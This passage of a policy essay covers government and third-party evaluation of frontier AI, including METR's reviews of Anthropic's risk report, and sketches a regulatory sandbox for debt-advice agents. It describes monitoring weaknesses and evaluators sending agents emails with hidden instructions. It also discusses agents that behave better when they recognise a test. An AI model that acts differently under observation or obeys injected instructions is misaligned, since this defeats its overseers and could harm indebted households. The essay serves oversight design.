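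A separate Singaporean trial, which three government agencies ran with Google from August 2025, tested only AI agents. *AI Agents Sandbox*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, summarises the May 2026 results. The agents showed promise for automation and public services, but the trial also found risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy. These results are useful for assessing products, but neither programme was meant to establish what the underlying models could do if misused, which CAISI and the British institute try to determine.

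### METR's access to Anthropic

Private evaluators sometimes get more access to a company than governments do. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

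METR then reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of the company's safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

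Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker. Readers of the public version would therefore have had more confidence in the monitoring than the reviewers did, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the private version.

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

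Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR seems to have gained deeper access in exchange for a less detailed public record, so readers have to trust its judgement where they cannot see the evidence.

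### If testers get in anyway, why offer relief?

These programmes could give opponents of AI sandboxes a strong argument. Testers have seen unreleased models, models without safeguards and a company's private risk report, and no government waived a rule to make this possible. If officials can get the information without granting an exemption, the exemption adds risk with no benefit.

Supporters of a formal bargain can reply that the access may end at any time. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The companies put the models on sale on 22 September. From then on, the institute could presumably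 test them as a customer, but customers can't switch off the safeguards.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the same complaint about private evaluators. That month Amodei had promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Gyges answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the company to meet the standards for a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't prove that its reviews are lenient, and its October review was not. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor's powers come from law.

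Companies have since made more voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Straits Times article *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the terms and reports that President Trump plans a ten-person oversight board.

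The reply is right that voluntary testing is weak, but this is a better argument for compulsory access than for waivers. A sandbox is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can leave, whereas a law can require access and punish refusal. The AI Office can already demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, and seek fines. It has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how well it will use them.

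If the law requires a licensed person to approve an AI agent's work, neither voluntary nor compulsory testing can show how the agent performs on real cases without that approval. The only way to find out is to lift the approval requirement, and this is the best case for a sandbox that involves frontier AI.

### An illustrative plan

This example uses an imaginary country and invented numbers. The country requires a licensed adviser to approve every indebted household's repayment plan before it goes to creditors. There are too few advisers, so people wait three months. Several companies have built agents on frontier models that read a household's bank records, work out what it can afford and negotiate with creditors by email. The regulator wants to know whether simple cases still need an adviser's approval.

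CIPL advises regulators to reserve sandboxes for products that are new, ready to test and face real legal uncertainty, and to use lighter tools when they can learn the same thing without a live experiment. The regulator therefore starts with a test that needs no exemption. Each agent works through 600 closed cases, including 150 in which a repayment plan would be wrong, perhaps because the person should file for bankruptcy instead. Evaluators choose the cases and keep them secret. They also pose as creditors and send the agents emails containing hidden instructions, on a closed network that a separate team has checked.

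CIPL also suggests that a sandbox for testing a specific legal position should have a narrow theme and a group of firms that start together, because this allows comparison. The regulator admits three companies on the same terms:

| Months | What happens | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agents work on closed cases, with no customers | Each agent misses at most 3 of the 150 unsuitable cases |
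| 3–4 | Each company's first 50 plans go out without prior approval | At most 5 of the 50 are unaffordable |
| 5–9 | The trial grows to 4,000 households in total | No company meets a stop condition |
| 10–12 | No new customers; the regulator analyses and publishes | The relief ends |

The relief waives only the requirement that an adviser approve a plan before it goes out. The sandbox plan lists what remains in force: laws on liability, data protection, fraud and discrimination, and every duty on the developer of the underlying model. None of these prevents the experiment, and CIPL recommends forbearance only "where appropriate". Texas likewise specifies that its own prohibitions remain in force.

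**Cap and comparison.** Only households that consent take part. The regulator randomly assigns 2,000 to a group whose plans still need the adviser's approval and 2,000 to a group whose plans don't. Households in the second group can cancel their plan within 14 days at no cost. If 4 per cent of approved plans turn out to be unaffordable, a trial of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent in the second group.

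Within a week of each plan being sent out, outside evaluators judge whether it is affordable. They are licensed debt advisers who do not know which group the plan came from. The regulator sets the standard and pays the evaluators, but a separate institution employs them. This follows the Federation of American Scientists' advice to keep those who set a standard apart from those who apply it. The companies can correct factual errors but have no veto. If two advisers spend 20 minutes each on all 4,000 plans, the work takes almost 2,700 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's time. CIPL tells regulators to provide enough staff and money before they open a sandbox, and a regulator that can't do so should not start.

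**Stop conditions.** If six or more of a company's first 50 plans issued without an adviser's approval are unaffordable, all its plans go back to advisers for approval. An agent with the usual 4 per cent failure rate would trigger this rule by chance in about one trial in 70. An agent that fails one household in five would trigger it about 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators can also pause an agent on the same day if it contacts any person or computer system outside its approved list. The hacking incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to include this condition.

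**Incidents and insurance.** Companies report serious harm within 24 hours and carry insurance for it, as in Utah's newer medical pilots. They also give the evaluators complete logs. Cover of £20 million would average £5,000 per household in the trial. Insurance suits this product because each household's losses are limited and insurers know roughly what bad debt advice costs.

Each company tests one version of its agent and asks the model's developer to keep the same model available for the year. If the model changes anyway, the agent is retested on the closed cases and then on a new batch of 50 plans. NHS England's change plan for Safe Summarisation works similarly.

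**Exit report and end date.** CIPL recommends publishing exit reports or summaries, but warns that this achieves little if nobody uses the lessons. Before the trial starts, the regulator therefore writes down what it will do with each result. If the households without approval do no worse, it will propose dropping the approval rule in simple cases for every firm, whether or not it took part. If they do clearly worse, the rule stays. The report gives the number of plans, errors, pauses and complaints for each company. CIPL also wants regulators to protect trade secrets, so the regulator may remove some details, but it chooses which ones and describes what it removed, as METR does. The relief ends after 12 months whatever happens. The agents remain legal after that with an adviser's approval, so no company can argue that ending the trial would cut off its customers.

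### Dangers the plan would not cover

Even if none of the 2,000 unapproved plans caused serious harm, such as the loss of a home, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 670. At that rate, a national service for 500,000 households a year would seriously harm about 750 of them. The regulator could not promise that the product was safe, but it could require continued checks on a sample after the trial.

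Some effects appear only at full scale. Creditors may accept an agent's offers when there are 4,000 of them but refuse them, or respond with their own agents, when there are half a million. If most households rely on agents built on the same model, one bad update could lead them all to get the same wrong advice in the same week. Fraudsters have much less reason to attack a small trial than a national service, so the evaluators' fake emails would be a better guide to that risk than the trial's record.

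An agent might also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report and accepts that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. A trial in real households is harder to recognise than a laboratory exercise, but the agent could still learn from an email or document that officials were watching.

The plan would place no limits on the model outside debt advice. Its developer could keep using more capable versions internally, a thief could steal the weights, and other customers could use the same model for tasks that no debt adviser would think to check. Advising 4,000 households without a mistake would not rule out the model being able to hack into their bank.
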